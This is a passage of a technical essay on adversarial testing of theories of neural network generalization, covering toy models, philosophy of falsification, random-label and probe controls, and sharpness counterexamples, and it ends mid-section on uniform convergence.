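# Designing adversarial test cases for theories of neural network generalization

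## What theories of generalization claim, and what makes a test adversarial

A neural network is a program that computes outputs from inputs using a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the network's outputs on a collection of examples with the right answers and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. Generalization is the trained network's performance on inputs outside that collection. Researchers have proposed many theories of generalization. Some give a formula for the error on new inputs, others attribute low error to a property of the network or its data, and newer ones are meant to predict how a model's behaviour will change with further training.

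To test a theory of generalization adversarially, a researcher picks the case where the theory seems most likely to fail, from among the cases it is meant to cover. Anyone can train a few small networks and record every weight during training, so it is easy to find some experimental results that agree with almost any theory. Forde and Paganini (2019) listed forming and testing hypotheses among the parts of the scientific method that machine learning research lacked.

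### A model with six weights

Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, use a model small enough to work out by hand. It multiplies each of six input features by its own weight and adds the results. The correct output is always +1 or −1. Each of the two datasets has four training examples and one held-out example. In the "real" dataset, every example has one feature of its own plus a sixth feature that all the examples share, and the shared feature always equals the correct output. In the "random" dataset, the shared feature is always zero, so the training examples provide no information about the held-out one.

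The loss on an example is half the squared difference between output and answer. Gradient descent, the standard training method, starts here from weights of zero. At each step it finds the direction that reduces each training example's loss fastest (the negative of that example's gradient) and moves the weights a small step along the average. The table gives the result on each dataset, along with two other weight settings that also fit the real data perfectly.

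| Fit | Weight on each of the four training examples' own features | Weight on shared feature | Training loss | Test loss | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, real data | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.8 |
| Gradient descent, random data | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Memorizing fit, real data | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Shared feature only, real data | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

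Test loss is the loss on the held-back example. The generalization gap is the test loss minus the training loss, which is 0.02 for gradient descent on the real data and 0.5 on the random data. The model is overparameterized, meaning it has more weights than training examples, so infinitely many settings of the weights fit the training data, and the training loss can't be used to tell which of them generalize well. Large networks generalize well, contrary to the conventional wisdom about overparameterized models, even though they can also memorize random labels. Much of the theory in this field is an attempt to explain that combination.

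A deep network stacks many weighted sums in layers and passes each through a simple nonlinear function. The numbers each layer outputs for a given input are called its activations. For real networks, the source of the new inputs also matters. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (Lyle, 2022) separates generalization within the training distribution, where the same process produces training and test data, from generalization outside it, where the process has changed. Most of the provable guarantees concern the first case, but predicting what a chatbot will do after a narrow course of extra training usually involves the second.

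This extra training is called fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. The six-weight model shows why its effects are hard to predict. If we fine-tune the model that gradient descent fitted to the real data on the fifth example alone, with the answer flipped from −1 to +1, the shared weight drops from 0.8 to −0.1, and the outputs on all four original examples shrink to a tenth of their correct size. The same fine-tuning does not change the four original outputs of the model fitted to the random data, even though both models had a training loss of zero beforehand.

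### Four kinds of claim

What would refute a theory depends on the kind of claim its proponents make, and the small model supplies a case of each.

A universal claim covers every case in some class, so one exception refutes it. "A model with more weights than training examples always generalizes badly" is universal, and the first row of the table refutes it. Theorems that cap the generalization gap for every network in a class have the same form. After an exception turns up, defenders often weaken "always" to "usually". A single case can't settle that claim, so it needs a different test.

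A quantitative law predicts numerical values. If the real dataset grows to n training examples of the same pattern, each with its own feature and weight, the algebra behind the first row gives a test loss of 1/(2(n+1)²), which is 0.02 at four examples and 0.005 at nine. A theory's scope is the range of networks, data and training methods to which it is meant to apply, and a law fails when its values are wrong inside that scope by more than the measurement error. A measured loss of 0.01 at nine examples would refute this law, but a loss of 0.5 on random data would not, because random data is outside its scope.

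Proponents of ranking predictors make a weaker claim. They compute a generalization measure, a number taken from the trained network or its training, and say that networks with a lower value will have a smaller gap. The sum of squared weights, an old candidate, ranks the first two rows of the table correctly but reverses the first and last. The fit that uses only the shared feature has the larger sum, 1 against 0.8, but the smaller test loss. How much one reversed pair matters depends on whether the proponents claimed a strict order or just a correlation.

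The remaining kind of claim names a mechanism, and it fails if the effect persists without the supposed cause. Chatterjee and Zielinski argue that agreement between the gradients of different examples, which they call coherence, causes generalization. In the real dataset, all four training examples push the shared weight the same way, so the average gradient is four times as strong there as along any example's own feature, which explains the 0.8 and the 0.2. They also alter the mechanism directly, by replacing the average of the gradients with the median in each component. Only one example pushes the weight on each own feature, so those medians are zero. On the real data, training then ends at the last row of the table, with a test loss of zero. On the random data, every median is zero, so the weights never move and the memorization disappears. Both outcomes fit the proposed mechanism. Good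 generalization in a network whose gradients did not agree would count against it, though coherence might still be one cause among several.

### What a failed prediction refutes

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959), the philosopher Karl Popper described scientists as proposing systems of statements and testing them step by step. He argued that one contrary case can refute a universal statement, but no number of agreeing cases can prove it. On this view, a theory must rule out some possible outcomes to have any scientific standing, and its standing depends on which outcomes it rules out.

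The physicist Pierre Duhem described the difficulty with this early in the twentieth century, in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (English translation, Duhem 1954). He allows that comparison with experiment follows simple rules in sciences that do not yet use mathematical theory. But a physicist derives a prediction from a theory together with auxiliary assumptions about instruments, conditions and background laws. If the prediction fails, the theory or at least one of these assumptions is false, and logic alone is not enough to tell which. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory, changed an auxiliary assumption by supposing an unseen planet, and found Neptune. They tried the same approach when Mercury strayed, but found no planet. The theory was wrong in this case, and general relativity replaced it.

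Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, argues that even if an experiment cannot conclusively refute an isolated hypothesis, it does not follow that a defender can always find an acceptable way to save it by adjusting something else. Some readers took Duhem to be making this second, much stronger claim.

Network experiments have their own auxiliary assumptions, for example that training ran to completion, that no test examples leaked into the training set, and that a measurement captures what its name suggests. Chatterjee and Zielinski questioned the last assumption after getting a result that seemed to conflict with their theory. The theory predicts low coherence on random data, yet AlexNet, an image classifier, had high coherence in its upper layers when they trained it on random data. They attributed this to the way coherence was measured. In a small two-layer model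 fitted to the random dataset above, the first layer memorizes the examples one by one, and its coherence score is 1, the value for gradients that have nothing in common. The second layer treats all four examples alike and scores 4, the maximum. A score over the whole network mixes the two, so it is above 1 despite the memorization. This is a reasonable defense of the theory because anyone can check it in the small model. But if high coherence over a whole network is compatible with pure memorization, that score is no longer a clean test of the theory.

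Two later writers turned these points into advice on choosing experiments. In *Strong Inference* (1964), the biophysicist John Platt credited the fast progress of molecular biology to a routine: list several rival hypotheses, devise an experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude one or more of them, run it cleanly, and repeat with the hypotheses that remain. Duhem denied that an experiment in physics can conclusively establish one of the rivals, because nobody can be sure the list is complete. Platt's routine avoids this objection if we take it only to eliminate hypotheses, not to prove the last one left.

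In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), the philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that a claim has passed a severe test only if the test would very probably have found a worse fit had the claim been false. Suppose a generalization measure ranks ten networks correctly, which would happen by chance about once in 3.6 million tries. If the networks differ mainly in how much training data they had, the test is still hardly severe, because a measure that tracks only dataset size would produce the same ranking. Bowers and colleagues make a related complaint about research on neural networks as models of human vision. In their view, researchers emphasize successful predictions on benchmarks and play down failures, which is unlikely to advance understanding.

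### Four conditions for an adversarial test

Taken together, these ideas give four conditions.

1. The experimenter fixes the prediction beforehand. Otherwise a flexible theory can absorb any result.
2. A serious rival predicts something else. A pass is then hard to get if the theory is false, and a failure points somewhere.
3. The case lies within the theory's scope. Outside it there is no prediction to fail.
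4. The experimenter checks the auxiliary assumptions separately, so that a failure counts against the theory and cannot be put down to a bad measurement.

The third condition causes the most disagreement. One popular theory is that networks generalize when training ends in a flat region, where small changes to the weights barely raise the training loss. Chatterjee and Zielinski object that in a linear model such as theirs, the curvature of the training loss is the same everywhere, so the good fit and the memorizing fit are equally flat. This is a fair objection to the claim that flatness is the fundamental explanation of generalization, but it doesn't affect the narrower claim that flatness predicts the generalization gap among deep image classifiers. Whether the test is adversarial or irrelevant therefore depends on the scope the proponent claimed before seeing it.

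### Learning mechanics and explanation after the event

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a theory of training resembling the mechanics of physics is emerging, and they call it learning mechanics. It would describe averages over many weights and examples, much as the gas laws describe pressure without following each molecule. They want it to make falsifiable quantitative predictions, and one of the tests they name concerns scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from its size, its amount of training data or its computing budget. Researchers currently get the exponents in these laws from experiments. Simon and colleagues consider calculating the exponents in advance a decisive test of any theory of scaling, and in April 2026 they knew of no theory that could do so reliably across realistic settings.

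Another of their tests is much weaker. Many theorists hypothesize that real networks roughly approximate infinitely large ones, and that finite size saves computation but usually hurts performance. Simon and colleagues say that evidence of a general benefit that only finite size can provide would falsify this hypothesis. No single experiment can produce such evidence, because it would have to rule out every other way of getting the benefit. They concede that nobody has yet made the hypothesis precise.

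They also want the theory's claims to be modest, and expect it to fail in many small-scale, handcrafted or otherwise special cases. This is reasonable, since every physical theory has limits, but adversarial tests are very often small and handcrafted. If defenders can dismiss a test as handcrafted after the theory fails it, no test can count against the theory. The theory's limits therefore need to be tied to something an experimenter can measure before the test, and one part of learning mechanics already permits this. When the weights barely move during training, a network behaves almost like a linear model and theorists can predict its test loss well. Simon and colleagues illustrate this limit with a small network of 200 hidden units, whose weights hardly move when its output is multiplied by 30 but grow and regroup when it is multiplied by 0.1. A critic can therefore measure how far the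 weights moved and design a test just inside the range where the theory should hold.

Chatterjee and Zielinski would not accept limits of this sort. They require a theory of generalization to apply to networks as people actually train them, without infinite limits, and across activation functions, loss functions and kinds of task. A theory that covers only nearly linear networks does not meet that standard.

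The strongest objection to learning mechanics concerns the first of the four conditions. In *Quick Paper Review*, on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI alignment research, LawrenceC (2026) wrote that the field had so far mainly produced more theory that recovers facts already known from experiment. Simon and colleagues report a case that fits this description. When researchers train a network on the full dataset at each step with step size η, its sharpness, here the largest curvature of the training loss, typically climbs to about 2/η and stays there. The value is 2/η because each step multiplies the distance from the minimum along a direction of curvature s by 1 − ηs. Once s exceeds 2/η, that factor is below −1, so the weights swing back and forth ever more widely. But researchers observed the plateau before they had a fuller explanation of why sharpness settles there instead of training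 diverging.

On Mayo's criterion, explaining a result that was already known counts less against a theory than it first seems. Mercury's anomaly was decades old when Einstein explained it, but it was still strong evidence for general relativity because the theory had no adjustable number that could force the fit. An explanation made after the event is weaker if its proponents were free to keep changing it until it matched. The theory of the plateau has also since yielded quantitative predictions about the path of the weights during training, and Simon and colleagues report that these predictions closely match experiment.

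The review allowed one exception, a rule for choosing step sizes. Theorists studying the limit of infinite width derived a way to rescale a network's settings so that the best step size for a narrow network stays nearly the best for a wide one, which takes more compute to train. The rule worked in tests on transformers, the architecture behind current language models, whereas under the usual scaling the best step size fell as width grew. LawrenceC noted that one can get the same rule from experiments or a toy model. This matters under the second condition, because the success then supports the elaborate theory and the simpler derivation equally. Days later, in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, LawrenceC partly retracted the criticism after finding that the rule grew out of a longer line of work on infinitely wide networks, which had made falsifiable predictions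 that were confirmed. Doubt about the larger promise remained, because nobody had established a theory of why overparameterized networks generalize or which features they learn.

The gap between description and prediction is even wider for fine-tuning. A commenter who defended deep learning theory under the *Quick Paper Review* thought it was a substantive claim, but not yet an easy one to falsify, that fine-tuning adjusts parts of a shared model of the world that the network learned earlier. Although writing Ruby is obviously closer to writing Python than to designing a jet turbine, the commenter saw no principled way to work that out in advance from the tasks' loss functions alone. Without one, a proponent can decide which tasks were "close" after seeing which ones changed.

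For nearly linear networks, there is a rule for how training on one example changes the output for another. The change depends on the inner product of the two examples' output gradients, called the neural tangent kernel. In the six-weight model, the kernel between the flipped fifth example and each of the others has size 1 for the real data and 0 for the random data, so we can calculate the damage, or its absence, before any fine-tuning. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning language models is close to linear in this sense. If so, a forecast from the kernel would satisfy the first condition, and measuring how far the weights and activations move during fine-tuning would help establish whether the third holds.

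## Controls in which there is nothing to learn or find

A null control reruns an experiment with the supposed cause removed. If the result is the same, something else must be producing it. The "random" dataset in the six-weight model is a null control. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) ran the same kind of control on full-sized image classifiers in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*.

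### Random labels and noise images

"Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization" assigned a random label to every photograph in the CIFAR10 training set, which contains 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. It then trained standard networks on these labels with the same settings it had used for the true ones. Two of the designs, Inception and AlexNet, are convolutional, meaning that they apply the same small filters all over the image. The others are multilayer perceptrons, which are stacks of fully connected layers.

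| Network (weights) | Test accuracy, true labels, regularized | Test accuracy, true labels, unregularized | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (1.65 million) | 89.05% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (1.39 million) | 81.22% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers (1.74 million) | 53.35% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
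| Perceptron, one hidden layer (1.21 million) | 50.39% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, although test accuracy was necessarily at chance. Training took only slightly longer than on the true labels. The networks also reached zero training error when pure noise replaced the photographs. When only some of the labels were random, test error rose steadily as the proportion of random labels increased.

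Regularization discourages complicated fits. The regularized runs in the table used weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero, and the convolutional networks also trained on randomly cropped images. Turning both off lowered test accuracy by about three points for Inception and about five for AlexNet, far less than the gap between either of them and the perceptrons. Regularization also did not reliably prevent memorization. Inception and the perceptrons still fitted random labels with weight decay on, though AlexNet did not.

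Regularization mattered more on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. A larger Inception network classified 77.84% of test images correctly with all its regularizers and 59.80% with none. Random guessing would get 0.1%, so the network kept most of its generalization without regularizers. The same network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels.

### Why capacity alone is not an explanation

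The capacity of a class of networks is, roughly, how many different labelings its members can fit. In an older style of theory, a network generalizes because its class is too limited to fit just anything. One standard measure is Rademacher complexity. For n training inputs x₁, …, xₙ, assign each a random sign σᵢ of +1 or −1, find the function h in the class that agrees best with the signs, and average over all assignments:

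R = average over σ of [ max over h of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

If outputs are limited to ±1, R is 1 for a class that can fit every labeling and near 0 for a class that can do little better than guess. The formula for R does not use the true labels. In the six-weight model, the weights on the examples' own features can fit all 16 labelings of the four training examples. R is therefore 1 on both datasets, even though the model generalizes well on only one of them.

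The argument against capacity then goes as follows.

1. A cap on the gap that rests only on capacity depends on the class of networks, the number of examples and perhaps the inputs. It has to hold whatever process generates the labels.
2. Random labeling is one such process. Inception's gap on random labels was about 90 points, so the cap must be at least about 90.
3. Changing the labels changed nothing that enters the calculation, so the cap for the true labels is the same.
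4. The unregularized gap on the true labels was about 14 points. A cap of 90 is correct, but it would be equally correct if the network had learned nothing useful.

The same reasoning rules out VC dimension, another measure of capacity, and uniform stability as explanations of generalization. Uniform stability measures how much the trained model can change when one example changes, and it also ignores the labels. Memorizing does not require an unusual network. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labeling of n inputs of d numbers each. For their CIFAR10 images, that is 102,352 weights, less than a tenth as many as the smallest network in the table has.

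Explanations that refer to the data, the training procedure or the particular network that training finds remain possible. Some theorists responded by computing capacity only over the networks that training is likely to reach, but others have since constructed cases where many of these narrower bounds also fail.

### Two replies

Networks can memorize noise, but *Detecting Learning vs Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) points out that label shuffling gives no information about how memorizing and learning mix when the labels are real.

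In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) looked for differences between training on real data and training on noise. If a network only stored its examples, all of them should be about equally hard. They trained a perceptron for one pass through the data from each of 100 random starting points and counted how often it got each of 1,000 examples wrong. On real data, the network got some examples right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time, whereas on noise images the error counts varied about as much as chance would produce. The results for real images with random labels did not fit chance either, which suggests that the network used some shared structure even there.

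Arpit and colleagues also randomized some of the labels. Accuracy on held-out data peaked before the network had fitted most of its training labels, and fell as it fitted the random ones. So the network learned the simple patterns first. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, greatly slowed the memorization of random labels but barely affected performance on real data. This qualifies what Zhang and colleagues said about regularization, but it strengthens their case against using capacity to explain generalization. If the amount of memorization depends on the data, a measure that ignores the data is unlikely to explain generalization. Arpit and colleagues conceded that it was still unclear why networks that can fit noise find solutions that generalize.

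The other reply is that none of this was new. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) reproduces the pattern with a degree-150 polynomial, using a penalty that is larger for higher powers. The polynomial fits structured data with a reasonable curve and can also fit pure noise exactly. A Gaussian process, a statistical method without a deep network, fits CIFAR10 perfectly with some labels altered, and its test accuracy declines steadily as more labels are altered. Zhang and colleagues had themselves found something similar in a linear model, which fitted a set of handwritten digits exactly and had a test error of 1.2%.

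Wilson also argues that decades-old theory can handle the result. Before seeing the data, give every possible trained network h a prior probability P(h), higher for simpler ones. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + √[ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ]

If h has a description K bits long, ln(1/P(h)) can be about K ln 2. A network that reproduces 50,000 random labels from ten classes needs a description of at least about 166,000 bits, because the labels contain that much information. The square root is then about 1.07, so the bound guarantees only that the error is below 107%, which is worthless. For true labels the description can be far shorter. Wilson cites a bound of this kind that guarantees, with 95% confidence, at most 16.6% error on CIFAR10 for a network with millions of weights. Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2021 that any good measure of generalization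 must differ between natural and randomized data, and such bounds meet that requirement.

Wilson is right that a theory able to distinguish the two cases already existed. But the bound takes the trained network as an input, and although it certifies that a compressible network with low training error will generalize, it doesn't predict that training will find one. Wilson offers some reasons why larger networks seem biased toward compressible solutions but calls this an open question. Both sides agree that Rademacher complexity and VC dimension fail here, and they disagree mostly about how much was left to explain.

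### Control tasks for probes

The same design works for claims about a network's internal representations. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the network may represent parts of speech, or the probe may itself have learned the task from its training examples.

To tell these apart, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept in every sentence. A probe can learn these tags only by memorizing them word by word. They defined

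selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

and applied it to ELMo, an early language model whose activations for a word depend on the sentence around it.

| Activations | Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
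| Untrained network on ELMo's word vectors | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The probe with a hidden layer is 0.1 points more accurate on the real task, but its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo because the probe can memorize almost anything. A probe on an untrained network is nearly as accurate as one on ELMo's second layer, but the selectivity figures suggest that it relies more on recognizing individual words. Accuracy alone could therefore understate what the second layer has learned about parts of speech.

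This control has its own auxiliary assumption, that random tags resemble the real task in every way that matters except grammar. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) disputes this. In English, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best solution is a lookup table. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probing method that reached 74.48% on random tags. It would count as the least selective probe in the comparison, but another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that the activations cannot contain anything useful for the random task, so all success on that task must come from the probe.

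A control has to target a shortcut that is actually available. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when patched into another run. Early states work more often, so a probe could score well using position alone. One control shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, so position alone does not explain their performance.

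### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite another network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. The method assumes that networks encode concepts as directions, though there are known exceptions. Researchers often score the directions automatically. One language model reads passages in which a direction is active and writes a short description, then a model uses the description to predict where else the direction will be active. A high score is supposed to mean that the autoencoder has found a concept the original network uses.

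Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried this on Pythia, a family of public language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They redrew the weights at random, keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix, and trained autoencoders on the activations. In many settings the scores were close to those for the trained models, especially at the larger sizes. In a further control, they fed the trained model a fresh random vector for every token (a word or piece of a word), so that no token had a consistent meaning, and the scores fell to about chance. The scores therefore do measure something, but random weights may pass along enough of the structure of ordinary text to produce similar scores without training.

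The trained models still differed from the random networks in a way the scores did not measure. In the trained models' later layers, the autoencoders' directions responded to a wider range of tokens, whereas in the random networks most responded to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues say they are not claiming that autoencoders find nothing extra in trained models.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized the autoencoder instead of the language model. Their main baseline starts each of the autoencoder's directions at random and lets it move only a little during training. It scored close to a normal autoencoder on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), finding single directions that predict a concept (0.69 against 0.72) and editing facts (0.73 against 0.72).

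This result is less damning than it sounds, because "a little" still leaves plenty of room to learn. It means a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting direction, which allows a turn of about 37 degrees. In the 2,304-dimensional space of one of the models tested, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given concept. After a 37-degree turn toward the concept, its cosine similarity with the concept can be about 0.6. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the editing score dropped to between 0.57 and 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for normal training.

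Korznikov and colleagues' other experiment is harder to dismiss because they knew which directions the autoencoders should find. They built artificial activations from 3,200 directions, some active far more often than others, and trained four kinds of autoencoder on them. All four accounted for 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right directions. The researchers present these results as a criticism of the metrics, not as a judgment of autoencoders.

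Some metrics distinguish trained autoencoders from controls better than others. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares trained autoencoders with an untrained one and with random activations. Scores based on matching directions to human-labeled concepts dropped sharply in both controls. Two popular scores barely changed, and another was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones.

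### A conspicuous but irrelevant feature

A related test leaves the thing to be found in place and adds a decoy. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, a way to find what a model represents as true without any labels. It pairs each question with the answer "yes" and with the answer "no", and trains a probe to assign the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true. The loss for each pair is

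[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero when one of them is 0. The hope was that few features of a model other than its knowledge would meet both conditions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that a probe can achieve a perfect loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, let h be 1 if a question has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h makes both terms of the loss zero, although it detects only whether the number of letters is even. The proof does not show whether a real probe would learn such a property, so they tested this with film reviews that a language model, Chinchilla, had to classify as positive or negative. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of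 each prompt.

On the ordinary prompts, the method recovered the sentiment of the reviews well. With "Banana" or "Shed" added to the prompts, its accuracy fell to 50%, and in many runs the probe perfectly separated the prompts by which word they contained. A probe trained with the correct labels still worked, so the information about sentiment was still present, but the method had picked up the more prominent feature.

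To make the data more realistic, Farquhar and colleagues also inserted a randomly chosen opinion from a character, "Alice", and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. They say they don't know what these probes track. It could be Alice's opinion, or only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in that opinion matches the one in the proposed answer.

Another defense is that a model will contain only a few truth-like features, so a researcher could list them all and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of many people and groups. I can't see how the Banana experiment could settle whether there are only a few such features, and a list of them would be better evidence.

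*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) extended the test to more methods, including some trained on easy labeled questions in the hope of generalizing to hard ones. The decoys were a character's agreement with an answer, extra punctuation and a change of tense. The methods were also tested on political statements, and most picked up a statement's political leaning even when the prompt asked whether it was correct. No method was reliable, and combining methods helped only partly.

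### Passing a null control

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-imaging study in which researchers showed photographs to a dead salmon in a scanner, and a standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. The paper recommends running every interpretability method on a randomized copy of the network and using the result as the null hypothesis. It also calls correcting such false findings "a low bar", because several incompatible explanations may fit the trained network equally well, and comparison with a random network doesn't help choose among them.

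Theories of generalization have the same problem. Gradient coherence, compressibility and a preference for simple patterns can all distinguish real labels from random ones, so the experiment that ruled out capacity as an explanation gives little reason to prefer any one of them. A measure can also pass this test and still fail on real data. For example, the sum of squared weights correctly ranks gradient descent's fits to the real and random data in the six-weight model. But when Zhang and colleagues preprocessed the handwritten digits before fitting their linear model, the square root of that sum rose from about 220 to 390 while the test error fell from 1.2% to 0.6%.

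## Counterexamples built by mathematical construction

Critics can construct a counterexample to a theory without training a network. They define a network or a dataset, work out its behavior algebraically, and show that it contradicts the theory. The calculation leaves little room to blame measurement error, but defenders can still reply that nothing similar occurs when people train real networks. Two well-known constructions of this kind target sharpness, which is how fast the training loss rises when the weights change slightly, and uniform convergence, the technique behind most proofs that put an upper bound on the generalization gap.

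### One function with many sharpnesses

The idea that flat minima generalize better dates from the 1990s. A minimum is a setting of the weights that no small change can improve. If it is flat, the weights don't have to be precise, so the network can be described more briefly, which suggests little overfitting. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) showed that the usual measures of flatness can differ between networks that compute the same function.

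The argument uses the rectifier, relu(z) = max(z, 0), a very common nonlinear function in deep networks. Multiplying its input by any positive number multiplies its output by the same number. We can therefore multiply one layer's weights by a positive number and divide the next layer's weights by that number without changing the network's output for any input.

Two weights are enough to see the consequence. Let the network's output be w₂·relu(w₁x), with one training example, x = 1 and y = 1, and a loss of half the squared error. For positive w₁ the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², so every pair with w₁w₂ = 1 is a minimum. At such a pair, the second derivative of the loss is w₂² with respect to w₁ and w₁² with respect to w₂. Their sum is the trace of the matrix of second derivatives, a standard measure of sharpness:

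trace = w₁² + w₂²

Here the trace is also the largest curvature in any direction, because the loss stays at zero along the curve w₁w₂ = 1.

| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Output for positive x | Trace | Highest loss within a distance of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | x | 2 | 0.011 |
| (10, 0.1) | x | 100.01 | 0.5 |

The two networks give the same output for every input, so they have the same test error on any data. Dinh and colleagues prove that, in a rectifier network with one hidden layer, any minimum with some curvature has an equivalent that is arbitrarily sharp, and that in deeper networks the loss can be made sharp in many directions at once. A third measure, the volume of the low-loss region around the minimum, is infinite for every minimum, so by this measure all minima are equally flat. In the two-weight model this region is a strip along the curve w₁w₂ = 1, and it narrows too slowly for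 its area to be finite.

Rescaling refutes the claim that a flatter minimum always generalizes better. If network A generalizes better than network B, we can rescale A until it is the sharper of the two without changing its test error. For the same reason, raw sharpness can't explain why a network generalizes.

The construction doesn't refute the claim that sharpness and test error go together among the networks people actually train. Dinh and colleagues accept the experimental finding that minima that generalize well tend to be flatter. Training may not reach the lopsided minima. In the two-weight model, gradient descent with very small steps keeps w₁² − w₂² nearly constant, so it reaches (10, 0.1) only if it starts out about as lopsided. With a step size η of 0.1, it can't settle there because the sharpness exceeds the highest stable value, 2/η = 20.

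Dinh and colleagues could not find a rescaling that breaks one measure, which searches for the highest nearby loss in a random subspace rather than in all directions. They broke it only after rewriting each weight vector as a length and a direction, which some practitioners do to speed up training.

### Repaired measures

The natural fix is to use a measure that doesn't change under rescaling. Relative flatness, introduced in 2021, multiplies a layer's curvature by the squared size of its weights. For the second weight in the two-weight model, this product is w₂² × w₁², which equals 1 at every minimum.

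A flatness measure corrected for one symmetry can still fail under another. Computing relative flatness exactly takes a lot of computation, so researchers have used an upper bound that contains the sum of squared weights in the last layer. A classifier's last layer has one row of weights per class, and the softmax function converts the resulting scores into probabilities that depend only on the differences between rows. In *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, Opazo (2026) points out that adding the same vector to every row therefore changes neither the predictions nor the exact relative flatness, but can make the upper bound arbitrarily large. For example, with two classes, one feature, and rows of 1 and −1, the sum of squares is 2. Adding 10 to both rows raises it to 202. Even the common convention of setting one class's row to zero changes the sum, giving rows of 2 and 0 and a sum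 of 4. Opazo fixes this by subtracting the average row from every row before computing the bound.

Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, propose a more general repair. They measure curvature relative to the Fisher information matrix G, which describes how strongly small changes in the weights alter the predicted probabilities. Their measure is the trace of G⁻¹H, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. They prove that it is invariant under any smooth reparameterization of the weights that preserves the function the network computes. Their experiments use an estimate that keeps only the diagonal of each matrix and is only approximately invariant. They report that, on two datasets of small images, the estimate tracks generalization in ways that raw sharpness does not.

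Invariance is easy to achieve, though, since even a constant is invariant. With squared loss and a perfect fit, G and H are equal when computed on the training inputs, so the exact measure only counts the directions in which the loss curves. (G usually has no inverse in this case, so the measure needs a generalized inverse.) For the six-weight model on the real data, that count is 4 for both the good fit and the memorizing fit.

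Another approach is to use raw sharpness only in combination with other quantities. In *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) derive an upper bound on test loss that contains both the sharpness and the size of the weights, and remark that simple rescalings that lower one often raise the other. The two-weight model is an exception because both quantities equal w₁² + w₂² and rise together from 2 to 100.01.

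### Uniform convergence

For a classifier chosen before anyone looks at the data, the error on a large random sample is close to the true error, just as a poll is close to the result of an election. Training breaks this reasoning because it chooses the classifier after seeing the sample. Uniform convergence gets around the problem by covering every classifier in some set H at once. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set S,

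max over h in H of | test error of h − error of h on S | ≤ ε

The gap is then at most ε for whichever classifier training picks from H. In the capacity bounds that failed on random labels, H contains every network with a given architecture. Later bounds use a smaller H, such as the set of networks whose weights stay near their starting values.

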